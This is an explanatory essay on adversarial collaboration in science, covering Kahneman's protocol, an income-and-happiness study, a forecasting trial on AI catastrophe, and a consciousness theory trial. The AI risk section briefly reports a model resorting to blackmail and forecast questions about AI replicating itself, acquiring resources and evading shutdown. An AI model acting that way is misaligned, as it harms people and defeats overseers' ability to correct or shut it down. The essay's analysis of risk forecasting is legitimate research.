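# Limits of adversarial collaboration in disputes over AI catastrophe and AI consciousness

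## How adversarial collaboration works and what it requires of a dispute

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would count for and against each side. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the method its name and its best-known protocol. Psychologists and economists have mostly used it on questions that an experiment or a dataset could address. More recently, researchers have tried it on two harder disputes: whether artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe this century, and which theory of consciousness is right, which bears on whether a machine could be conscious. Neither dispute is close to having a decisive test. Whether the method can still be useful in these disputes depends on what it requires of a dispute, and its record on easier questions gives a fair idea of those requirements.

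### From "angry science" to a protocol

Scientific disputes usually play out in journals as a critique, a reply and a rejoinder. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a 2022 lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman called this "angry science". Critics caricature the opposing position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position destroyed. Their targets respond the same way, and hardly anyone concedes anything. Kahneman had experienced this himself, as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had been publishing critiques of his work with Amos Tversky for thirty-seven years.

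Kahneman's own attempt at something better began some forty years before the lecture, when he and Anne Treisman, his wife and collaborator, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, get Treisman to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and run it. The result would come out as he had predicted, and within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she designed a test of his view. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit" of seeing an unwelcome result. Before an experiment, theorists reason from the theory to a prediction, and they rarely spot the small adjustment that would let the theory survive a surprise. Once they have the result, they can easily work backward to that adjustment. Someone who accepted a test in good faith can therefore sincerely reject it after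 seeing the result.

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) published a protocol for adversarial collaboration. A scholar who is tempted to write a critique proposes joint research instead. If the opponents' theories are far apart, or their laboratories work very differently, they ask a trusted colleague to serve as arbiter, who coordinates the work, rules on disagreements and collects the data. The opponents then design a first study together. Each looks for results that would change their mind at least somewhat, and states beforehand how they would interpret an outcome that went against them. The arbiter writes these statements down because people misremember them. If the opponents disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication that both accept.

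Both sides also accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each may then propose a further experiment, which makes use of the objections people think of when they see results they dislike. They publish one article under all their names. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions, while the opponents add separate discussions of their remaining disagreements. The arbiter also controls the data, has the casting vote on where to publish, and may publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate. Everyone works to deadlines because delay tends to cause discord.

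These rules came out of a sometimes unpleasant dispute between Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is logically impossible. Kahneman argued that people judge by resemblance to a stereotype. Later versions of the problem asked how many women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists", and Hertwig suspected that some readers might take this to mean all women who were either. He proposed a less ambiguous phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that the error would disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would persist. Barbara Mellers served as arbiter.

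Separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit each description. In the first experiment, the average was 24.6 for bank tellers and 40.2 for Hertwig's phrase, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed dropping an unrelated filler item from the questionnaire, and the error disappeared, with averages of 21.4 and 21.8. Kahneman proposed a third experiment with five filler items, and the error returned, with averages of 14.3 and 22.8. Nobody had foreseen this pattern. Kahneman held that the first and third experiments had conclusively refuted the ambiguity explanation, and offered a new account of the second. Hertwig granted that ambiguity mattered less than expected but thought it too early to rule it out. Mellers and colleagues reported that they still disagreed, but considered the exercise a success because it had produced surprises and new hypotheses to test.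 They also presented the method as new, but the journal acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done much the same in a dispute about goal setting.

### A success: income and happiness

A more complete resolution came two decades later, in a dispute over income and happiness. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year, based on more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked yes-or-no questions about feelings on the previous day. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness keeps rising well past $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day, to mark how they felt on a continuous scale. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so every doubling of income went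 with the same gain in happiness.

The two opponents in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) agreed from the start that both studies had tried to measure the same thing, that phone sampling measured it better, and that both results were valid. They then asked how both patterns could be present in the same data, and hypothesized that happiness levels off as income rises only for an unhappy minority.

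They could check this in Killingsworth's existing data. They first fixed the income at which happiness would have to level off. The upper end of the 2010 threshold was $97,000 after adjusting for inflation, so they split the sample at $100,000. They then used quantile regression, which measures how a chosen point in the distribution, rather than the average, changes with income. For the score that separates the least happy 15% from everyone else, the slope was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, too small to distinguish from zero. A doubling of income went with about 1.3 extra points on a 100-point scale below the threshold and about 0.2 above it. At the 30th percentile the slope hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people it grew steeper above $100,000, which neither side had anticipated. The flattening among the least happy and the steepening among the happiest offset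 each other, which helps explain why the average had looked like a straight line.

Both sides had made understandable mistakes. The Gallup questions did not distinguish contented people from very happy ones, because respondents with high incomes already averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings. Kahneman and Deaton had therefore, in effect, measured unhappiness. Killingsworth had examined only averages, as most social scientists would have done. All of these effects are small, with a correlation of just 0.09 between happiness and the logarithm of income.

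The circumstances were very favourable. The dispute concerned the shape of one curve. Killingsworth already had the data, and both men accepted them as the better evidence. The answer also let each man keep a version of his published finding, so neither had to accept defeat. Killingsworth and colleagues acknowledged that they were lucky the two studies matched so closely.

Even so, the agreement did not settle the matter for anyone else. Deaton took no part, and a note in the article warns readers not to assume his endorsement. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objected that the $100,000 threshold came from the older study and was not estimated from the newer data. When Arslan let the data determine the curve, the evidence for any flattening among the unhappy was weak. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, estimated the threshold and got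 nearly the opposite result, a plateau for happy and unhappy people alike, but starting at around $200,000. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, added that a snapshot of different people at different incomes cannot show what more money would do for "the unhappy group". Two of these three critiques challenged a threshold that the adversaries had not disputed, which shows that two opponents can agree on an assumption that a third party would question.

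### How often participants change their minds

By the time of the Edge lecture, Kahneman expected the method to persuade few people. "People don't change their minds," he said, at least not about anything that matters, and he included himself. He had publicly retracted a chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* after the experiments behind it failed to replicate, then noticed that his view of how the mind works had not changed at all. The Templeton Foundation was funding five large adversarial collaborations on consciousness, including the brain-imaging trial of two leading theories. The theorists had promised to take unfavourable results seriously, but Kahneman predicted that they would break that promise.

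The only systematic evidence from participants is a little more encouraging. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 scholars from 18 projects and received replies from 29, who had worked on 13 of the projects. About ten (34%) reported that beliefs had shifted, seven (24%) reported no shift, and twelve (41%) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Nobody said that the results favoured their adversary, and five complained that their adversary had not changed their views enough.

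These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Every respondent came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The answers are also self-reports, and nobody measured the respondents' beliefs before and after they collaborated.

Isch and colleagues still think the method is worthwhile, for reasons that do not require anyone to change their mind. Most respondents rated the joint work above their other publications, none rated it lower, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those had reservations. Many theories in social science hold under some conditions and fail under others, so a study that identifies those conditions makes progress. Arbiters reported seeing how each team, working alone, would have made choices that led to confident and contradictory results. Kahneman similarly argued that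 researchers intuitively pick experiments that are likely to support them, while an adversary pushes for ones that could embarrass them. The 2022 article *Keep your enemies close* extends this point to definitions, which scholars can choose in ways that protect a favoured theory from rejection.

Adversarial collaboration also has an audience. A theorist who explains away one bad result after another may never notice the pattern, but Kahneman argued that everyone else eventually does. This seems the strongest case for the method, but it requires that onlookers be able to tell when a result has gone against someone.

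### Four conditions

Four conditions emerge from this record.

The sides must predict different results. Hertwig and Kahneman were able to start with different predictions about a single phrase. This condition is harder to meet when the theories are meant to explain different things. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from one of the collaborations on consciousness, explains that a given experiment then tests one theory directly, while the others yield predictions only with auxiliary assumptions, which are premises the theories themselves do not supply. Proponents of those other theories have little confidence in these predictions, so they lose little when the predictions fail.

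The result must arrive in time to be useful. Killingsworth's data already existed, so no one had to wait for new experiments. In research on working memory, however, the Bartlett Lecture *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* warns that one or two joint experiments will not resolve a debate that has lasted a decade. Academic psychologists can usually wait for more experiments, but people deciding how to regulate a technology often have to act sooner.

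The parties must agree beforehand on what the result would mean. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, only partly met this condition. The adversaries listed 44 measures of rigidity and kept the only one they all accepted, but they deliberately left open how large a difference would count, because they thought any cut-off would be arbitrary. Conservatives were more rigid by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, so believers in an asymmetry can cite the direction of the difference while sceptics cite its size. The alternative is to accept an arbitrary cut-off, as the proponents did in *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom* when they registered 20% in advance as a problematic level of student support for restrictions.

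Finally, the result must bear on the main claim. This requirement is in tension with the demand for differing predictions. According to the same report on active inference, the search for a test on which every theory predicts something can push researchers towards compromises, and they end up testing something peripheral. The income study avoided this problem because the dispute was about the curve in the data itself. The AI risk trials could not avoid it because they used questions resolving by 2030 to examine a disagreement about 2100.

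### Three senses of "untestable"

People often call claims about AI catastrophe or AI consciousness untestable. "Untestable" can mean three things, and each creates a different kind of problem for an adversarial collaboration.

If two sides can't find predictions on which they differ, it can mean that no possible observation bears on the claim. Suppose someone holds that the world began five minutes ago, complete with fossils, old newspapers and everyone's memories. Believers and doubters expect to see exactly the same things, so even a better protocol would give them no differing predictions to test.

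In some disputes, only the disputed event would settle the matter. The claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is definite, and people disagree about it sharply. But if it came true, nobody would be left to record the result, and it could not be proved false until the end of the century. Earlier evidence can still raise or lower the probability, so the adversaries have to agree on some earlier observation to stand in for the event, and then argue about how strong that evidence is.

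Evidence can also arrive after decisions are due. A legislature that votes on AI rules in 2027 can't use the answer to a forecasting question that resolves in 2030, however fairly the two sides designed it. In that case, the adversaries need a question that resolves sooner, or the legislature needs to pass rules that it can revise when the answer arrives.

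## The AI risk trials: why near-term questions barely moved long-term estimates

### The charge that forecasts of doom are unfalsifiable

Critics often complain that no observation could count against AI risk forecasts. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AIs built with anything like current methods will develop alien goals and, once powerful enough, kill everyone in pursuing them. The three critics are from Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and do not demand an existing superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the friendliness of today's chatbots as weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. The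 critics reply that one could equally suspect a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

The two sides also interpret the same incidents in opposite ways. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues see both as recognizably human behavior. Nobody had agreed beforehand what such incidents would mean, so each side can cite them as evidence for its own view.

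Barnett and colleagues also argue that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. This argument is in tension with the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, because it implies that the theory made a prediction that failed. They answer that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory after each surprise. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, instead explains the lack of observed plotting by suggesting that AIs may not bother trying to escape or take over if they don't know they could. That is a reasonable defence, but it also means that good behaviour from weak systems can offer little reassurance about strong ones.

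The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter with past cases, a reliable theory or a personal record of accuracy. Insurers can use past accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones, but nobody has comparable data or theory for extinction by AI. A good record doesn't help much either, because errors about very unlikely events barely affect ordinary accuracy scores. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better,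 even with a logarithmic score. They don't object to such forecasting as research, but they don't think governments should restrict AI development because of it.

Defenders of forecasting doubt that governments can do without it. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy debates already rest on implicit forecasts. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Molly Hickman adds that explicit probabilities let others track who predicts AI progress well. So far, superforecasters and domain experts have been about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions in the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

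*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a middle position. It compares AI risk to a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. Giving both numbers shows how much of the uncertainty is due to ignorance.

None of this answers the complaint that nothing would change a worried person's mind. People with high estimates could answer it only by naming, in advance, observations that would lower their estimates. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked some of them to do so.

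### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a trial in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in a 2022 tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in that tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the trial, had recommended or approved the domain experts in this group. Because the sample was small and chosen for its extreme views, partly through the funder, its medians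 can't be generalised to experts as a whole.

The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction and any collapse that began before 2100 and kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Nobody could confirm that a collapse met this definition until the million years had passed, so the participants looked for cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030.

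The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Sceptics and concerned participants argued on an online forum and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

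By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the political response to AI, which had picked up after GPT-4's release. Only one cited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

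Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, since in a closing survey each side could list most of the other's best arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned case left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics had also received extra reading and question sessions with AI risk experts, while the concerned group received no equivalent. The trial was therefore a better test of whether sceptics had overlooked the case for concern than of whether concerned people had overlooked the case for scepticism.

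Unlike most adversarial collaborations, the trial also lacked a result. Killingsworth and Kahneman could look at data together, but these participants had only arguments and guesses about 2030. The organisers needed a way to measure how much the answers might eventually matter.

### Two measures of a crux

The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own estimate. If U is the ultimate question and C is the crux, this formula reproduces the trial's published figures:

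VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), with logarithms to base 10

D measures how much accuracy, in logarithmic score, someone would expect to lose by keeping the old estimate p when the new evidence supports q. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%. In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if AI did this and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The question is worth 0.0045 to her, about 2% of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

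The value of discrimination is how much the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people:

VOD = G(now) − [w × G(yes) + (1 − w) × G(no)]

Here G is the logarithmic gap between two people, the sum of D calculated in both directions. The weight w is a compromise between their probabilities that the crux resolves "yes". A positive score means they expect to disagree less.

For the best question by this measure, participants estimated how likely METR or a similar group was to conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and evade deactivation. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. One of two versions of this question was expected to produce the greatest convergence for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median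 pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability of "yes" on the crux | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability comes from the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds. Blake's odds are 15 to 85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 31.5 to 68.5, or 0.460. The geometric mean is 0.285, or a probability of 22.17%. The expected gap is then 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap.

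Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points instead, a fall of 5.35%. They seem to have taken the percentage fall from a logarithmic scale and applied it to a gap measured in percentage points. On the logarithmic scale, the gap falls from 0.493 to 0.466, or by about 5.3%, and taking 5.35% off the original 22.7 points gives almost exactly their figure. Measured in percentage points, the gap falls by about 4.6%. The same step explains their expected gap of 33.1 points for another pair, Riley and Claire, where direct weighting gives 32.9. The difference is too small to affect their conclusions.

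The "if no" estimates are a more serious weakness, because the participants never gave them. The organisers calculated them from the other answers, assuming that each person's probabilities were consistent. A careless "if yes" estimate therefore distorts the "if no" estimate as well.

### Why the expected shifts were small

A forecaster who expects their own estimate to rise or fall on average should already have changed it. Yael's two possible estimates, weighted by Yael's own probabilities, average to the current 22.9%. Since Blake hardly moves either way, Yael should expect the gap to be about as wide in 2030 as it is now. If the crux is instead given Blake's 15% probability, the expected gap shrinks to 20.9 points. The expected narrowing comes almost entirely from their disagreement about how likely the crux is.

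This rule leaves someone with a very low estimate little room for expected change. A person at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to later holding an estimate of 1% or more, because a higher chance would push the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%. A sceptic who expects to learn little by 2030 is therefore being consistent. A surprising event could still change an estimate a lot, but even a "yes" on autonomous replication would move the median sceptic only to 1%. That is ten times the original estimate but still about 24 percentage points below the median concerned participant's.

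Consistency alone does not explain the small shifts on the concerned side. Someone who puts the risk at 25% could give a 75% chance to ending up at 1%, if the other outcomes would make them almost certain of catastrophe. None of the 2030 questions came close to this. If evaluators found no autonomous replication by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant would still be at about 23%. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would lower the estimate to 2%, but the group gave this only a 5% chance.

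Calling these participants' views unfalsifiable goes too far, because they named observations that would greatly reassure them. But the critics are partly right. The evidence most likely to arrive, several years without dangerous capabilities, would do little to reassure the participants.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question whose answer would bring them much closer, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less. The answers to several questions together might do more, but the organisers did not ask how participants would respond to combinations of events, so the trial did not test this.

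### Cruxes that mattered to only one side

The two groups also wanted to know different things. The table gives the value of information for the median person in each group, as a share of the value an oracle would provide.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Evaluators find autonomous replication, resource acquisition and evasion of shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
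| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 0% | 0% |

Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. The organisers think that participants saw such a change as a sign of new evidence and were not deferring to authority. But a crux of this kind doesn't explain what would lead the superforecasters or alignment researchers to change their minds. It can also widen the gap between the groups' estimates. If the alignment researchers did not become less worried, Riley's estimate would rise from 30% to about 34%, while Claire's would stay at practically zero.

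Rosenberg and colleagues report that, apart from these changes of mind among peers, the two groups' top cruxes did not overlap. That finding depends on how the questions are ranked. Autonomous replication is well down the sceptics' list in absolute terms, but second as a share of the possible information. The two groups had at least one question in common, though neither expected to learn much from it.

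Economic growth, a common topic in public arguments about AI, was a poor indicator of risk. Many participants saw no clear link between 4% growth and catastrophe, or did not find such growth surprising. The concerned group found growth above 15% worldwide in some year before 2070 very informative. But ten of the 22 participants thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four saw no effect. Some regarded such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, others as a sign that people had learned to control it. People who agreed on when AI will transform the economy could therefore still disagree about how dangerous it is.

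Some of the zeros may reflect poor wording. Both groups cared about whether AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, yet a question about published demonstrations of this tendency scored zero. One participant thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce to mean much.

### Different worldviews or different burdens of proof

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the disagreement is about more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about complex futures usually fail. The concerned group put more trust in arguments with several steps, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had often been fatal to less intelligent species. A concerned participant called the two approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Sceptics multiply the probabilities of all the steps that lead to extinction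 and get a low probability of extinction, while concerned people do the same for everything that must go right for humanity to survive and get a low probability of survival.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a post on LessWrong, contrasts AI with asteroids, where enough data will bring people to agree whatever they believed at first. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the data don't determine which framework to use. This would help explain why evidence that impresses one side doesn't move the other.

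But the trial is weak evidence for a general difference in worldview, because its participants discussed only AI. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that if the concerned group didn't also trust long arguments on other subjects, its approach to AI might be special pleading. Another reader suggested that the groups' positions explain their styles of argument rather than the reverse, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to supply a theory, while a sceptic can point to the record. A third reader accepted this but still thought that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade good forecasters counts heavily against it. The institute has proposed testing whether the difference persists in other debates and whether trust in theoretical arguments correlates with accuracy.

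### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides seem much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic put the chance of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) brought this finding to a wider public, reporting that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe.

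However, the question covered not only extinction but also a halving of the human population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. On the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%, about as far apart as ever. On the chance of a large drop in well-being through human misuse of AI by 2100, the sceptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%. Two people can therefore agree on the total probability while one mainly fears extinction and the other widespread misery.

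The two groups also disagreed about timing. The concerned group put the chance of one of these outcomes at 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% from then until 3023. The sceptics' figures were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. The sceptics thought that physical skills, wide deployment and a long tail of difficult tasks would take far longer. The long-range agreement is no easier to test than the original dispute.

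The disagreement about this century may matter less for policy than it appears to. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 at 1%, while the median concerned participant put it at 32%. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of such a disaster called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

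## Consciousness theories after failed predictions, and the step from brains to machines

Unlike the AI risk trial, the best-known adversarial collaboration on consciousness produced a result for the opponents to argue about. They had agreed in writing what would count as failure, and at least one of each theory's predictions then failed. Kahneman had predicted that the opponents would not take such results seriously.

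### The trial and its pass marks

The trial, run by the Cogitate consortium, compared two theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this process. The broadcast begins with "ignition", a sudden surge of activity. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a system's integrated cause-and-effect structure, and a number called phi measures how much consciousness the system has. IIT's proponents expect this structure to lie mainly at the back of the human cortex.

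*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, which proponents of both theories had endorsed. Laboratories with no commitment to either theory collected the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results for 256 participants. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, was used for 120 of them, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the brain's magnetic fields, for 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

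Participants watched for rare targets in a series of clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Most images were not targets, and in any block half of them belonged to categories that participants could ignore. The researchers could therefore look for brain activity associated with seeing an image rather than responding to it.

| Test | IIT: required result and outcome | GNWT: required result and outcome |
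|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds the content | Category and orientation decodable at the back of the cortex. Passed, though IIT's proponents did not regard this test as critical. | Category and orientation decodable in prefrontal cortex. Category only, apart from a faint orientation signal in MEG. |
| How long it lasts | Activity and content at the back that last as long as the image. Passed for some features, but not for orientation. | Prefrontal ignition when the image appears and when it disappears. Only the first occurred. |
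| Which areas synchronise | Sustained synchrony between early visual cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects. Failed. | Brief synchrony between prefrontal cortex and those same areas. Failed on the preregistered measure, but appeared on an exploratory one. |

Using the electrode data, a classifier distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy at the back of the cortex and about 70% in prefrontal cortex. It could identify which way a face was pointing only from activity at the back of the cortex. The researchers found no information in prefrontal cortex about which particular face or object a person was seeing, although participants plainly saw these details.

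GNWT's most serious failure concerned timing. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the image appeared and one when it disappeared. The same analysis found that pattern in ten electrodes in visual cortex, so the failure is unlikely to be due to an insensitive method. IIT did better on timing, but the support was modest, with 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain staying active for as long as the image lasted.

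The worst result for IIT concerned synchrony. The theory required synchrony to last as long as the experience and to occur in the gamma band, a range of fast brain rhythms. The researchers found only brief synchrony at low frequencies, and they could attribute most of it to the initial response to the image. They declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### How each camp explained its failure

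IIT's proponents accept that the trial did not confirm their synchrony prediction, but mainly blame the recordings, which had only 12 electrodes in early visual cortex, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. They also suspect that they named the wrong frequency band, since some synchrony appeared between 2 and 25 hertz. Finally, they object that the consortium included channels that were active for only part of the time the image was shown, although the preregistered analysis called for channels that stayed active throughout. Ferrante and colleagues report that restricting the analysis to active electrodes gave similar results. That weakens the objection about channel selection, but it can't make up for the shortage of electrodes in early visual cortex.

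Otherwise IIT's proponents were pleased, because the contents of experience did persist at the back of the cortex. Stanislas Dehaene, one of GNWT's main architects, thinks they deserve little credit for this. In his Collège de France lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) argued that any physiologist would have predicted it, because visual neurons keep responding to images even under general anaesthesia. GNWT predicts the same activity but classes it as non-conscious, and the trial did not test phi, IIT's measure of integrated information.

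GNWT's supporters replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace…’*. They stress that ignition did follow the appearance of an image, regardless of how long the image lasted or whether it mattered to the task. They put the predicted window at 200 to 800 milliseconds, wider than the 300 to 500 in the preregistered plan. They also argue that because every image was clearly visible, the trial could not test the theory's central claim, about the difference between conscious and non-conscious processing. The plan included a second experiment in which participants would miss some of the images through inattention, but the consortium had not published it when Dehaene gave his lecture.

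Dehaene says the ignition that failed to appear at the end of each image was never a core prediction. He thinks participants probably noticed each image, then turned their thoughts elsewhere and paid no attention to its disappearance. The original plan partly supports him, since Melloni and colleagues expected a second ignition only "if this offset is consciously detected". But the same plan assumed that people would experience each image for as long as it was on screen. The consortium also finds it odd that the workspace, which is supposed to hold whatever we are conscious of, would show no response when a face gives way to a blank screen. The opponents had agreed on a criterion that depended on what participants noticed, but had not agreed on how to check this.

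### What a null result is worth

IIT's proponents blame their failed prediction on an assumption about electrodes, and GNWT's proponents blame theirs on one about attention. Either camp could be right. As the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out, almost every prediction depends on auxiliary assumptions about instruments, participants or conditions, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or one of these assumptions is false.

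How much a failed prediction should count against a theory depends on how likely the instruments were to detect the effect. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that synchrony is present with probability 0.95 if a theory is true and 0.2 if it is false, and that the instruments report synchrony 5% of the time when there is none. If they detect real synchrony with probability d, the chances of a null result are:

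P(null if true) = 0.95 × (1 − d) + 0.05 × 0.95

P(null if false) = 0.20 × (1 − d) + 0.80 × 0.95

With d at 90%, the probability of a null result is 0.1425 if the theory is true and 0.78 if it is false, so a null result counts about 5.5 to 1 against the theory. Someone who began at even odds should drop to about 15%. With d at 30%, the probabilities are 0.7125 and 0.90, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1, and the same person should drop only to 44%. A positive result from these weaker instruments would still count 2.9 to 1 in the theory's favour, so a theorist with poor instruments stands to gain more support from a positive result than they would lose from a null one.

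Opponents need to agree on d before seeing the result, because afterwards each will be tempted by a different value. Melloni and colleagues promised more than 90% power to detect medium-sized effects, but they based this on the number of participants. The researchers had no control over where the patients' electrodes went, so early visual cortex could still end up with only 12. The electrode data favoured the absence of synchrony by factors of only 1.15 to 4.9, so some of these comparisons were close to uninformative. The MEG data favoured it by a factor of more than 3 in every case, but IIT's proponents also dispute how the consortium chose the brain regions for that analysis.

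### When an adjustment is legitimate

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed that a reasonable adjustment to a theory, unlike an excuse, should yield a new prediction that could fail. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier attributed this to an unseen planet and calculated its position, and astronomers found Neptune close to that position. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found that planet.

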